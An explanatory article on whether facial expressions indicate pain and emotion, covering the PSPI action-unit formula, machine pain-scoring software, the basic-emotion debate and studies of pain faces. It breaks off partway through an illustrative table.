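# Facial expression as an indicator of pain, and the validity of machine pain scores

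## Pain, the face and the machine pain score

A machine pain score is a number or category for pain that software produces, wholly or partly from an image of a person's face. Developers intend such software mainly for people who cannot describe their own pain, such as infants, sedated patients and older adults with severe dementia. People in pain often lower their brows, tighten the skin around their eyes and wrinkle their noses, and carers take those movements as signs of pain. Software can measure the movements from camera images, but it is harder to establish that the resulting score measures pain, which is an experience rather than a movement. Hospitals and care homes already face this question. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration classified one product that scans the face, PainChek Adult (Saravanan, Lewis and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis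 layer for pain assessment*).

### Pain, nociception and pain behaviour

Many clinicians and researchers use the definition of pain from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which revised it in 2020 for the first time since 1979. The IASP now defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". The word "resembling" means that pain does not require an injury. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020), written by the task force that revised the definition, gives the example of phantom pain, which people feel in a limb they no longer have. The task force kept the reference to tissue damage because it separates pain from other unpleasant experiences, such as itch and nausea.

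The 1979 definition ended with the phrase "described in terms of such damage", which the task force dropped because it made pain seem to depend on speech. Its members first preferred "perceived as such damage", but gave that up too after critics warned that it might exclude newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals. Three philosophers whom the task force consulted, Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, said the old wording confused what it is to be in pain with how others can tell. The 2020 definition covers only the experience. According to one of its six accompanying notes, verbal description is one of several behaviours that express pain, and "inability to communicate does not negate the possibility" of pain in a human or an animal.

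The definition still has critics. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner argue in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that it prescribes a link between pain and tissue damage yet permits exceptions to that link. But an alternative definition that Cohen and Quintner helped write in 2018 also makes pain an experience, which is the part that matters for machine scoring.

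Nociception is the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli. According to the University of California, San Francisco's page *Nociception versus Pain*, a cut or burn excites thin nerve fibres, which send signals to the spinal cord. Circuits there can pull the hand away or raise blood pressure largely without the brain, but pain requires the brain. During surgery under general anaesthesia, a patient's heart rate may rise in response to the operation while the patient feels nothing, which is nociception without pain. After some strokes, a patient feels pain without nociception.

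Pain behaviour is what a person does when in pain, such as groaning, limping, pulling away, grimacing or talking. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, point out that nobody can measure the experience directly, so every method of assessment relies on something observable, either a bodily change or behaviour. On their account, a patient who answers "seven out of ten" is behaving too, so a spoken number and a frown are the same broad kind of evidence, though one may be better than the other.

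### Self-report and observational scales

Self-report is the patient's own account of pain. Clinicians most often use the numeric rating scale (NRS), on which patients rate their pain from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). On the visual analogue scale, patients mark a point on a line instead. Children can point to one of a row of drawn faces, and *Towards Intelligent Pain Monitoring Systems* (2026), a survey of pain technology, also recommends these face scales for adults who struggle with numbers. *Beyond the Ladder*, a guide to acute pain care, says self-report remains the reference standard for patients who can communicate, meaning that clinicians and researchers check other measures against it.

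Self-report holds that place despite well-known weaknesses. Prkachin and Hammal observe that a patient whose rating falls from 8 to 4 after rehabilitation is not necessarily in half as much pain. In one of their own experiments, people who had given the pain of cold water the highest possible mark on a line often chose words for a much milder pain on a questionnaire soon afterwards. In experiments by the psychologist Kenneth Craig, people who watched someone else calmly bear electric shocks later rated their own shocks as less painful. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the pain itself changed or only how people reported it.

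Some patients cannot report their pain. *Metric Anatomy of Pain*, a critical review of assessment tools, states that this is true of up to 70% of patients in intensive care. Dementia affects a larger population. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) gives as background that up to 42% of general hospital in-patients have dementia, and that pain affects up to 57% of people with dementia who arrive on an unplanned medical admission. Many people with mild impairment can still report their pain meaningfully, so the need for a substitute grows as the dementia becomes more severe.

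The usual substitute is an observational scale, a checklist on which a carer scores behaviour as a sign of pain. *Physicians' and nurses' experience of using the Abbey Pain Scale (APS)* traces the Abbey scale to Australian care homes in 2004. It has six items, including vocalisation, facial expression and change in body language. The carer rates each from 0 to 3, and a total of 14 or more out of 18 counts as severe pain. Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) has five items worth up to 2 points each, and a total of 2 is enough to indicate pain. The Pain Assessment Checklist for Seniors with Limited Ability to Communicate (PACSLAC-II), which also includes the face, as PAINAD does, has 31 items that the observer marks as present or absent.

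These scales record responses, a limit that follows from the definition of pain. *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients*, on disorders of consciousness, treats such responses as consistent with felt pain but not proof of it. The behaviours also have other causes. Saravanan and colleagues give a vignette of Mrs L, an 84-year-old woman with dementia who yelled when staff moved her and resisted bathing. Staff blamed the dementia until an examination pointed to osteoarthritis, and her agitation eased after pain treatment. The researchers conclude that no single behaviour is specific to pain and that carers' scoring varies with the tool, the setting and the rater. The evidence for individual scales is uneven. The systematic review *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* found good agreement between raters on the Abbey scale (0.75 to 0.88,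 where 1 is perfect) but limited evidence for the scale overall.

Cost is the more immediate reason clinicians look for something else. Experts recommend frequent assessment for people with severe dementia, but Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPain*, note that care homes often do not carry it out because regular checks in person are expensive. In hospitals, the problem is that staff may never have met the patient before and so cannot tell whether silence is unusual for them. Software could check a patient's face many times a day, but it would still be estimating pain from behaviour.

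### Coding the face: action units and PSPI

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, breaks any facial expression into numbered action units (AUs). Each AU is one visible movement that a muscle or group of muscles produces. AU4 is brow lowering. Because FACS records only the movement, an angry frown and a pained frown both receive AU4. Trained coders also grade most units from A (a trace) to E (the strongest possible), which researchers convert to numbers from 1 to 5, with 0 for no movement. Prkachin and Hammal estimate that a coder needs about 100 hours to learn the system and then about 100 minutes to code one minute of video, which makes it impractical for bedside use in almost all clinics.

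Researchers have used the Facial Action Coding System extensively to describe faces in pain. Prkachin and Hammal cite a systematic review of 37 studies in which a small set of movements, coded as action units (AUs), reliably distinguished painful from painless conditions: brow lowering, tightening around the eyes (AU6 or AU7), raising of the nose and upper lip (AU9 or AU10), and opening of the mouth (AU25, AU26 or AU27). Eye closure (AU43) also distinguished them in studies of patients, but less dependably in experiments. The same movements indicated pain in people with and without cognitive impairment.

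Prkachin and Solomon (2008), in *The structure, reliability and validity of pain expression*, turned part of this set into a score. They filmed no actors: 129 people with shoulder pain moved both the sore and the healthy limb through a range of tests, rated the worst pain of each test, and repeated the procedure on a second occasion. Brow lowering, eye tightening, nose and lip raising, and eye closure appeared to form a single expression. The Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score (PSPI) adds them up:

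PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

The term "max" means that only the larger of the two values counts. AU6 and AU7 are contractions of two parts of the same ring of muscle around the eye, and AU9 and AU10 come from neighbouring muscles that lift the nose and lip, so adding both members of a pair would come close to counting one movement twice. AU43 is either 0 or 1. The highest possible score is therefore 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16. One face, worked through:

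| Action unit | Movement | Possible values | This face | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | Brow lowering | 0–5 | 3 | 3 |
| AU6 | Cheek raising | 0–5 | 2 | 0 (AU7 is larger) |
| AU7 | Lid tightening | 0–5 | 4 | 4 |
| AU9 | Nose wrinkling | 0–5 | 1 | 0 (AU10 is larger) |
| AU10 | Upper lip raising | 0–5 | 2 | 2 |
| AU43 | Eyes closed | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PSPI | | 0–16 | | 10 |

On the PSPI, a face with the strongest possible frown and the tightest possible lids, but open eyes and a still nose, scores 10 out of 16. A person asleep with a slack face scores 1 for their closed eyes. An open mouth adds nothing to the score, although the review of 37 studies linked it to pain. A PSPI of 10 has no fixed counterpart on the 0 to 10 self-report scale, because the PSPI measures facial movement rather than the patient's own judgement of their pain.

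The formula also applies to a single instant. In *Pain Expressions in Dementia* (Browne, Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues, 2019), trained coders scored older adults frame by frame, at roughly 5,000 frames per recorded segment, and agreed closely (correlations of 0.94 and above with a full view of the face). Someone must then choose how to summarise the frame scores. If a patient winces at 10 for one second of a one-minute clip and scores 0 for the rest, the peak is 10 and the average is about 0.2.

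### From image to score

Software that scores pain from the face works in stages. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence in its free toolkit for analysing faces. The program first finds the face in the picture and locates landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then uses them to crop the face, turn it upright and scale it to a standard size, so that a tilted head does not look like a change of expression.

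The next stage extracts information from the standard image. Some programs estimate action units, which a person can check against the picture. Others skip action units and use a neural network, which developers adjust until its outputs match the labels on many example videos. The network learns its own features, and Wu and colleagues concede that humans cannot interpret them. Older programs used features that engineers designed by hand, such as measures of edges and skin texture, and usually performed worse.

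In the last stage, the program turns the features into an output, which may be a PSPI value, a level such as mild or severe, or a yes or no. For example, the pain function in Wu and colleagues' toolkit classifies a four-second clip as pain or no pain. A network can estimate only what its labels measure, and developers have used labels as different as a coder's PSPI score, the temperature of a heat probe and the patient's own rating.

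Even the transparent route depends on which movements the software can detect. Wu and colleagues' toolkit estimates the strength of 14 action units. The available training data determined this selection, which excludes AU7 and AU43. The PSPI formula would give the face in the table 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 from those estimates alone, even if every estimate were correct.

### Five approaches

Action-unit scoring automates the FACS coder's work and then applies a formula such as PSPI. This lets a clinician see which movements produced the score, but the method is limited to what the formula can capture.

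Networks trained end to end, such as Wu and colleagues' classifier, predict pain scores directly from video, without first measuring action units. In *ReMiX-MAE*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to reconstruct hidden patches of faces from colour, heat and depth recordings. They then froze it and trained a small add-on to predict patients' own ratings from ordinary phone video. Such a network may pick up cues that PSPI omits, but it may also pick up cues unrelated to pain, and its users would have trouble telling whether it had.

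Emotion-category software assigns the face a label such as sadness, fear or anger. The *SeetaPsych v1.0* toolkit (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a cropped face and returns a probability for each of seven categories (neutral, anger, disgust, fear, happy, sad and surprise), which do not include pain. Anyone who uses such output to assess pain has to assume that a sad or fearful label indicates pain.

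A fourth design combines a machine's reading of the face with a checklist filled in by a carer. In PainChek, for example, 9 items come from the camera and 33 from the carer. The total is therefore only partly a machine's reading of the face, and any test of it also tests the carer's answers.

The remaining approach combines video of the face with skin conductance (a measure of sweating), the heart's electrical activity or muscle activity. Prkachin and Hammal caution that skin conductance and heart rhythm reflect general arousal, which fear also raises, so these signals may be ambiguous in the same way as the face. Most of them also need sensors on the skin, which is less convenient than using only a camera.

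The approaches can overlap. Wu and colleagues let their pain classifier use the toolkit's estimates of action units or emotions, which combines three of the approaches in one program.

### Five tests

Consistency is how often a facial pattern appears when the state people take it to express is present. Similarly, if people on a street have umbrellas up in 80 of 100 rainy hours, open umbrellas have a consistency of 80% as a sign of rain.

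Specificity is how often the pattern is absent when the state is absent. Suppose people on a beach also put up umbrellas against the sun, and the umbrellas stay down in only 60 of 100 dry hours. Their specificity as a sign of rain is 60%. A sign can have high consistency and low specificity, or the reverse. For example, an umbrella that is always open has perfect consistency as a sign of rain but zero specificity.

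Generalisability is whether a link that researchers find in one group or setting holds in another. A cake recipe that works at sea level can fail in the mountains, where the air pressure is lower, and bakers can't discover this by baking only on the coast.

A measure is repeatable if it gives the same result when nothing has changed. A bathroom scale, for example, should show the same weight when a person steps off and straight back on. Repeatable readings can still be wrong, as they would be from a broken scale that shows 70 kilograms for everybody. Researchers often express repeatability as an intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 is perfect.

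A score is valid for a particular interpretation and use if evidence supports interpreting and using it that way. For example, a bathroom scale is a valid measure of body weight but a poor measure of physical fitness. Similarly, there could be enough evidence to use a machine pain score to prompt a nurse to check on a patient again, but far too little to use the same score to set a dose of morphine.

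## Whether faces show negative emotion

A carer who treats a label from emotion-category software as a finding about the patient assumes that each of a few emotions moves the face in its own recognisable way. Psychologists have argued over this theory for decades. Negative emotions matter most here because clinicians have tried to use the software's labels for them to assess pain.

### The basic-emotion view

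Charles Darwin proposed in 1872 that particular faces express particular emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that he assumed these pairings rather than discovering them. Paul Ekman, the co-author of FACS, built a research programme on this idea, now called the basic-emotion view. In the 1960s he photographed the Fore people of Papua New Guinea going about their day, labelled each face with an emotion based on what he knew of the situation, and concluded that the Fore used the same expressions as Americans.

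On this view every basic emotion has a prototype, a typical set of movements around which real expressions vary. The usual proposals for the four negative emotions are these:

| Emotion | Proposed face | Action units |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Brows lowered, upper lids raised, lids and lips tightened | 4, 5, 7, 23 |
| Disgust | Upper lip raised | 10 |
| Fear | Brows and upper lids raised, or lids raised and lips stretched | 1, 2, 5 or 5, 20 |
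| Sadness | Inner brows raised and drawn together, lip corners pulled down, plus a deeper fold beside the nose or a raised chin | 1, 4, 15 with 11 or 17 |

Supporters suggest some of these movements were useful to our ancestors. Widened eyes may let a frightened person see more of the surroundings, and a wrinkled nose may keep out contaminated air.

Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, two leading defenders of basic emotion theory, wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of muscle actions and every experience of an emotion. They and their colleagues have also extended the list of emotions to more than 20, with expressions that involve the head, posture and voice as well as the face. To explain exceptions, supporters often say that people hide or adjust the natural expression. In one experiment, preschool children unwrapped a broken pair of cheap sunglasses in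 front of the adult who gave it to them. They smiled and said thank you, but many looked down, slumped and complained about the present. A basic-emotion theorist would say the smile covered the real expression. Rival theorists doubt there is one real expression to cover. They think an angry person may scowl, smile or go still, depending on who is present and what they are trying to achieve.

Software that labels emotions relies on more than the cautious version of the view. Its developers must assume that the face usually appears when the emotion does, that it rarely appears otherwise, and that both hold for people unlike those in the training pictures. Microsoft's website once stated these assumptions when describing its Emotion API, which scored photographs for eight categories of emotion that it said were "understood to be cross-culturally and universally communicated" by particular expressions.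 Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, observe that the makers of several such tools have assumed a match between feelings and faces that researchers still dispute.

### How Barrett and colleagues judged the evidence

Five scientists from psychology, neuroscience and computer science wrote the 2019 review. They examined more than 1,000 published findings, according to *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019), a notice from the Child Emotion Lab, the laboratory of one of the five. Two of the scientists, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, listed their own earlier papers among those that had taken the common view for granted.

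In one kind of study, researchers try to produce an emotion, for example with a film clip, use a questionnaire to check that the participant feels it, and record how the face moves. In the other, they show people a face and ask what emotion they see. Only the first kind can test whether angry people scowl.

Barrett and colleagues graded consistency, which they call reliability, using cut-offs from earlier work on emotion. They count the evidence as strong if a face appears in 70% to 90% of cases, moderate at 40% to 69%, weak at 20% to 39%, and as no support below that. They applied the same bands to specificity where they could, but most researchers had not reported how often a face appeared without the emotion it is thought to express. The review therefore lists specificity as unknown for spontaneous expressions in adults.

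Consistency is the probability of a scowl given anger, but software that infers anger from a scowl needs the probability of anger given a scowl. Suppose that a patient is angry in 10 of 100 observations and scowls in 3 of those 10, and also scowls in 9 of the other 90, while concentrating or trying to read without glasses. Specificity is then high, at 90%, but only 3 of the 12 scowls, or 25%, occur with anger.

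No bodily measurement can single out one emotion. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same in anger. Researchers therefore have to rely on what participants say they feel, or on their own judgement of what a situation should make people feel. Participants can misjudge or misdescribe their emotions, so a weak link between facial expressions and reported emotions may partly reflect inaccurate reports. This caution applies to every result below, whether or not it supports a link between expression and emotion.

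### What faces do during negative emotions

The review drew on a meta-analysis that pooled results from 37 articles on adults, mostly in laboratories. People made the predicted face more often than chance for every emotion tested except fear. An expanded version covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants, and on average the predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes. The averages for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%, so none reached the moderate band.

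The evidence is weakest for fear. When a masked stranger approached one-year-olds in one study, 13% made the facial movements proposed for fear and 37% made those proposed for joy. The wide-eyed, gasping face proposed for fear also means different things in different cultures. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand tend to see it as a threat.

Faces show anger slightly more reliably, but people often express it in other ways. In a study that filmed families at home for four days, children in quarrels and similar situations raised their voices 42% of the time and scowled 16% of the time. When another team held down infants' arms, 24% made the proposed anger face and 54% made the proposed surprise face. The infants could not report what they felt, and may have been surprised or merely uncomfortable rather than angry.

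Newborns wrinkle their noses at sweet, salty and bitter liquids as well as at sour ones, for which the basic-emotion view predicts this expression of disgust. Babies also do not always do it for lemon juice. Frowning, which the same view links to sadness, was the most common facial movement among the children filmed at home in situations that the researchers had classified as anger. Young babies also draw their brows into the slanted "sad" position when trying to lift their heads.

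Barrett and colleagues conclude that a scowl may express anger on a given occasion, but is not the one expression of anger. They do find consistent evidence that infants' facial movements, together with the voice and body, signal distress, interest and arousal. These signals are less specific than an emotion label, and closer to what a nurse usually wants to learn from a face.

### A quarrel over the same numbers

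Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, ran three further meta-analyses on the six classic emotions (happiness, surprise and the four negative ones). The first included only studies that used FACS to look for the complete predicted face, which accompanied the emotion in 13% of episodes on average. The second also included partial expressions and other coding systems, and the average rose to 23%. The third found an average correlation of 0.30 between the strength of the emotion people reported and the strength of the predicted expression. Disgust scored highest overall and surprise lowest. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

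Witkower, Rule and Tracy replied in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) that the data supported the opposite conclusion. They noted that the association was up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects that personality and social psychologists had reported. They also objected to Durán and Fernández-Dols leaving out studies that compared the same person at different moments, and not counting amusement as happiness in the main analysis. They argued that a fuller set of studies would have shown even larger effects.

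The critics are right that facial expression and reported emotion are linked, and that psychologists would usually call the link large. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in reported emotion account for about 9% of the differences in expression (0.30 squared). If both follow a bell curve, about 60% of people whose expressions are stronger than average will also report stronger emotion than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. An effect of this size can support a theory about why faces move, but it is much too weak to show what one person is feeling.

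The objection about comparing people with themselves deserves more weight in a hospital. Some people barely move their faces and others grimace readily, which lowers the correlation between expression and emotion across people. A nurse who knows a patient's usual face, or software that has recorded it, could in principle do better than the averages suggest. Confirming this would require evidence from the patients concerned, but the pooled studies are mainly of healthy adults in laboratories.

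### Why a word list raises agreement

Much of the apparent support for the basic-emotion view comes from studies in which people judge faces. Researchers typically show viewers a photograph of somebody posing one of the prototypical expressions and ask them to choose from a short list of emotions, such as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. A 2002 meta-analysis by Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled 87 such studies with more than 22,000 participants, and 95% of the studies used a list. Viewers mostly chose the expected word.

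People agree far less about which emotion a face shows when they have to find a word themselves than when they choose one from a list. In a 2018 study by Ramprakash Srinivasan and Aleix Martinez, speakers of six languages labelled 35 faces in their own words. The table compares their answers for the faces closest to the prototypes with the pooled results for people who chose from lists. All figures are as reported by Barrett and colleagues.

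| Emotion | Expected word chosen from a list, viewer and poser from the same culture | Expected word chosen from a list, different cultures | Expected word or a synonym offered freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 73% | 65% | 40% |
| Disgust | 77% | 62% | 25% |
| Fear | 72% | 58% | 35% |
| Sadness | 79% | 68% | 37% |

The two studies used different pictures and viewers, so the list may not explain the whole gap, but there are good reasons to think it explains much of it.

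The simplest problem with asking viewers to choose an emotion from a list is that the list excludes other answers. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a viewer who thinks that a scowling man has indigestion or has just heard a bad pun. The viewer still has to choose an emotion, and the experimenter records agreement. In one older experiment, viewers agreed that a frowning face showed fear because the list had no better option.

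Participants can also answer correctly by elimination. In some versions, they hear a story about an angry person and choose between a photograph of a scowl and one of a smile. Someone who can tell pleasant from unpleasant will get every answer right, even with no idea what an angry face looks like. With longer lists, viewers tend to choose words they have not yet used, which also raises the score. They see the same faces and words repeatedly, so they can learn the intended pairs during the session. Researchers have even obtained "recognition" of invented emotions with invented expressions by this method.

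Until 2008, claims that people everywhere recognise the same six emotions from facial expressions rested largely on three articles, all published by 1972, about four samples from remote societies. Since then, researchers have tested more such groups, often with freer methods, and have mostly found much weaker agreement. Studies of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, found no support for the predicted pairings of faces and emotions, either when one group labelled faces freely or when another matched faces to stories.

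Ekman has objected that words describe faces badly and that free labelling has no agreed way to decide which answers are synonyms. Both criticisms are fair, although the first applies equally to choosing from a list of emotion words. Neither method tests whether the people photographed felt the emotion. They were mostly posing and had no reason to feel angry or afraid, so even 100% agreement would show only that viewers share a belief about what angry people look like.

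Emotion-category software has the same limitation as the list, because it can only return the categories its developers gave it. SeetaPsych, for instance, can only assign its existing labels, even if the person on camera has a stomach ache.

### Actors with a story to play

Posing studies have a similar weakness. Researchers usually give untrained volunteers a one-line scenario, such as being insulted and very angry about it, and the volunteers tend to pose a stereotyped expression. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* by using 604 photographs of professional actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Each actor had played a detailed scene, such as a biker walking out of a bar just as a man reverses a Porsche into his motorcycle.

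A group of 839 volunteers read the scenes without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each scene would evoke each of 13 emotions. The team assigned each scene to the emotion with the highest typical rating. Three human experts then coded the actors' faces with FACS. The team had planned to use software for the coding, but found that it made systematic errors on certain action units.

To compare two faces, Le Mau and colleagues calculated a match score:

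match = 2 × (action units in both faces) ÷ (action units in the first + action units in the second)

The score is 1 if the two faces use identical units and 0 if they share none. For example, the anger prototype has units 4, 5, 7 and 23. If an actor shows units 4, 7 and 17, the faces share two units and the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (4 + 3), or about 0.57.

The team then analysed the photographs by machine in two ways. In the first, a program grouped scenes with similar ratings, without being told which emotions to look for, and the team chose the grouping in which the actors' faces matched best, which had 80 groups. In 34 of these the faces matched at least moderately, with scores of 0.4 or more, but only one of the 34 resembled a basic-emotion prototype, fear, and another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise. In the second analysis, the team tested whether actors made the predicted face for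 scenes assigned to each of the 13 emotions and not for other scenes. Fear, happiness and surprise showed moderate consistency and specificity, but the other ten emotions, including anger, disgust and sadness, did not.

The result for anger is the most informative of the negative ones, since 128 scenes evoked anger and only 24 evoked disgust. The team also settled some ties between emotions by how closely the face matched the prototype, which if anything favoured the basic-emotion view. However, actors may deliberately avoid the obvious expression to be more interesting. A photograph also captures only one moment, and the face may have matched the prototype a second earlier. Because the actors were pretending, the study is good evidence that skilled portrayals of anger and sadness vary widely, but only indirect evidence about people who are really angry or sad.

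Two more groups of about 840 people each rated the faces, one seeing them alone and the other seeing them with the scenes. The emotion people saw in a face shifted with the scene. Barrett's best-known illustration of this is a cropped photograph of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. The uncropped version shows Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

### The case from millions of videos

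*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues, is the largest study on the other side. It analysed 6 million videos from 144 countries rather than laboratory recordings or posed expressions. A neural network trained on human judgements scored 16 kinds of expression, including anger, sadness and pain, and other software identified the context, such as a wedding or a sports match. Each expression tended to appear in particular contexts, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world.

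This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that cultures simply invent their expressions, and human coders could not have analyzed nearly as many videos. But the videos don't record how anyone felt. If people at funerals in many countries make a face that raters call sad, the face may come from grief or from a shared understanding of how to behave there. The network's labels also reflect its raters' ideas about which faces count as sad. And millions of videos can show consistent differences between contexts even if the face is a poor guide in any single video.

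Studies that use self-reports come closer to measuring felt emotion. Hume AI, a company Cowen founded that sells software for measuring expression, compared people's ratings of their own emotions with their facial movements in North America, Europe and Japan. It reports that the links between particular movements and particular feelings were similar in Japan and the United States, but that expressions of disgust, amusement and joy were more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. If so, software that uses one threshold for disgust would miss more of it in Japanese patients, even though the underlying movements were the same.

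Barrett accepts that a flexible theory can absorb a good deal of variation, but asks how much it can absorb before it stops predicting anything. In her view, context helps create a face's meaning rather than only adjusting a meaning already there. Supporters of basic emotions reply, in effect, that a noisy signal still carries information. The disagreement matters less for software than it seems to. Keltner and Cordaro themselves hold that no set of movements corresponds to every experience of an emotion, which already rules out reading a patient's feeling from the face alone with any confidence.

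### A "sad" child at a blood test

*Evaluation of Digital Face Recognition Technology for Pain Assessment in Young Children* (Sakulchit, Kuzeljevic and Goldman, 2019) describes a small pilot study at BC Children's Hospital in Vancouver. The researchers photographed children under six in rapid bursts before, during and after a needle went in for a blood test. They uploaded the pictures to Microsoft's Emotion API, which scored each one from 0 to 1 on anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The study included 77 children according to the paper and 67 according to the hospital.

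The researchers reported that the software's sadness scores rose and its neutral scores fell during the needle procedure, compared with before. They did not report that the software found the children mainly sad. They also compared the software with FLACC, an observational scale on which staff rate a child's face, legs, activity, crying and consolability. During the procedure, FLACC scores had a correlation of 0.887 with the sadness score and −0.841 with the neutral score.

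These high correlations suggest that the software picked up something real, but it is less clear what. FLACC includes the face and crying, so a child who grimaces and cries will score high on it for some of the same reasons that the software reacts. Neither measure separates pain from fright at the needle or anger at being held still. The hospital's account mentions that a wheezing child who kicks against an inhaler can get a high FLACC score without much pain. The children were also too young for reliable self-report, and the software could not have identified pain because it was not among its eight categories. The study showed that the children's faces changed in a way that the software associates with its label for sadness. This does not establish that they became sadder after the blood test, though Ran Goldman, who led the study, said that would surprise nobody.

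If the researchers had ignored the emotion label and treated the score as a crude measure of distress, they would have had a reasonable idea to test further, ideally on children who were frightened but not in pain. The label makes the output risky on a ward, because a carer who reads "sad" may offer comfort or look for signs of depression, and one who reads "angry" may think the patient is difficult. If a camera had labelled Mrs L, the woman with undiagnosed osteoarthritis, as angry, staff would have been even less likely to examine her for pain.

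Staff should not take a "neutral" label as a sign that a silent patient feels nothing. If the predicted face appears in only about a fifth of emotional episodes, software that detected that face perfectly would still miss about four episodes in five. There is also no good evidence for using a sad or fearful label as a pain score, which would require two uncertain inferences, from the face to the emotion and from the emotion to pain. Software trained on pain itself at least avoids the first.

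## How often pain shows in the face

The most direct way to test the face as a sign of pain is to film adults who can speak, ask them how much it hurts, and compare their expressions with their answers. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Miriam Kunz and Stefan Lautenbacher, psychologists in Germany, and their colleagues. Since 2007 they have applied heat to volunteers and coded their faces with FACS in much the same way, so their studies are easy to compare but share any weakness of the method.

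### Which movements appear

*Facial muscle movements encoding pain* (Kunz, Meixner and Lautenbacher, 2018) reviewed the 37 studies behind the usual list of pain movements. Tightening around the eyes was the most frequent movement. But a movement can be more common with pain than without it and still be absent most of the time, so the list tells us little about how often people in pain make each movement.

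Two of the group's other studies counted how often each facial movement appeared. *Relationship of 5-HTTLPR Polymorphism with Various Factors of Pain Processing* (Kunz, Hennig and colleagues, 2016) was mainly about a serotonin gene. The researchers pressed a heated plate against the lower legs of 127 healthy volunteers, ten times at 3°C above each person's pain threshold and ten times at 3°C below it. In *Faces of clinical pain*, Kunz, Prkachin and colleagues (2021) recoded 126 of the patients with shoulder pain whose videos Prkachin and Solomon had used for the PSPI. They coded all 44 action units instead of the original 11, using only the tests in which a physiotherapist moved the sore arm.

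| Movement | Appearances per 100 painful heat pulses | Appearances per 100 movements of a sore shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes tightened (AU6 or AU7) | 41 | 121 |
| Mouth opened (AU25, AU26 or AU27) | 22 | 56 |
| Brows lowered (AU4) | 22 | 33 |
| Nose wrinkled or upper lip raised (AU9 or AU10) | 15 | 40 |
| Eyes closed (AU43) | 5 or fewer | 34 |
| Brows raised (AU1 or AU2) | 12 | 14 |

The figure of 121 is possible because some patients tightened their eyes more than once during a test. The shoulder tests also gave patients more time to grimace, since they lasted up to 15 seconds, compared with 7 seconds of coded video for each heat pulse. Even so, their faces moved a lot for people who rated the pain at only 2.8 out of 10 on average. In the heat experiment, eye tightening barely reached the moderate range that Barrett and colleagues used for emotions (40% to 69%), and every other movement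 fell below it.

### How closely behaviour follows the rating

Labus, Keefe and Jensen (2003), in *Self-reports of pain intensity and direct observations of pain behavior*, pooled 85 results from 29 studies that compared people's ratings of their pain with observers' records of their pain behaviour. Meta-analysts convert correlations to z before averaging them, and the average here was z = 0.26, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Pain behaviour includes more than facial movement, so this result is only an approximate guide to the face.

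Differences in reported pain account for only about 6% of the differences in behaviour. This link is no stronger than the correlation of 0.30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between emotions and the facial expressions predicted for them.

The association was stronger in some circumstances:

- 0.40 when people rated their pain soon after the observation
- 0.37 when observers combined the behaviours into one overall score
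- 0.35 when the pain was acute
- 0.30 when the patient had chronic low back pain

Timing is the easiest of these factors to act on. A nurse who compares this morning's grimace with this afternoon's rating is partly comparing two different pains. Neither the observers' training nor the measure of behaviour they used made a significant difference, so software that codes the face more accurately than a person does would not necessarily come closer to what the patient reports.

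Faulty ratings explain some of the gap. Prkachin and Hammal point out that patients interpret rating scales differently from one another, and that one patient may use a scale inconsistently. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, they lower the correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of behaviour measure)

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the behaviour measure 0.7, where 1 is perfect, an observed correlation of 0.25 would imply a true correlation of about 0.33 (0.25 divided by the square root of 0.8 × 0.7). For measurement error to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.25, both measures would need a reliability of only 0.25, which is too low for any clinical use. Better rating scales would therefore help, but pain and behaviour would still often fail to match.

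### Changes in one person and differences between people

An average correlation can hide the difference between two questions. One is whether a person grimaces more as their own pain rises. The other is whether people with more pain grimace more than people with less. The answer to the first can be yes while the answer to the second is no, as these made-up figures show:

| Patient | Gentle movement: rating (0–10) | Gentle movement: PSPI (0–16) | Full movement: rating (0–10) | Full movement: PSPI (0–16) |
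|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
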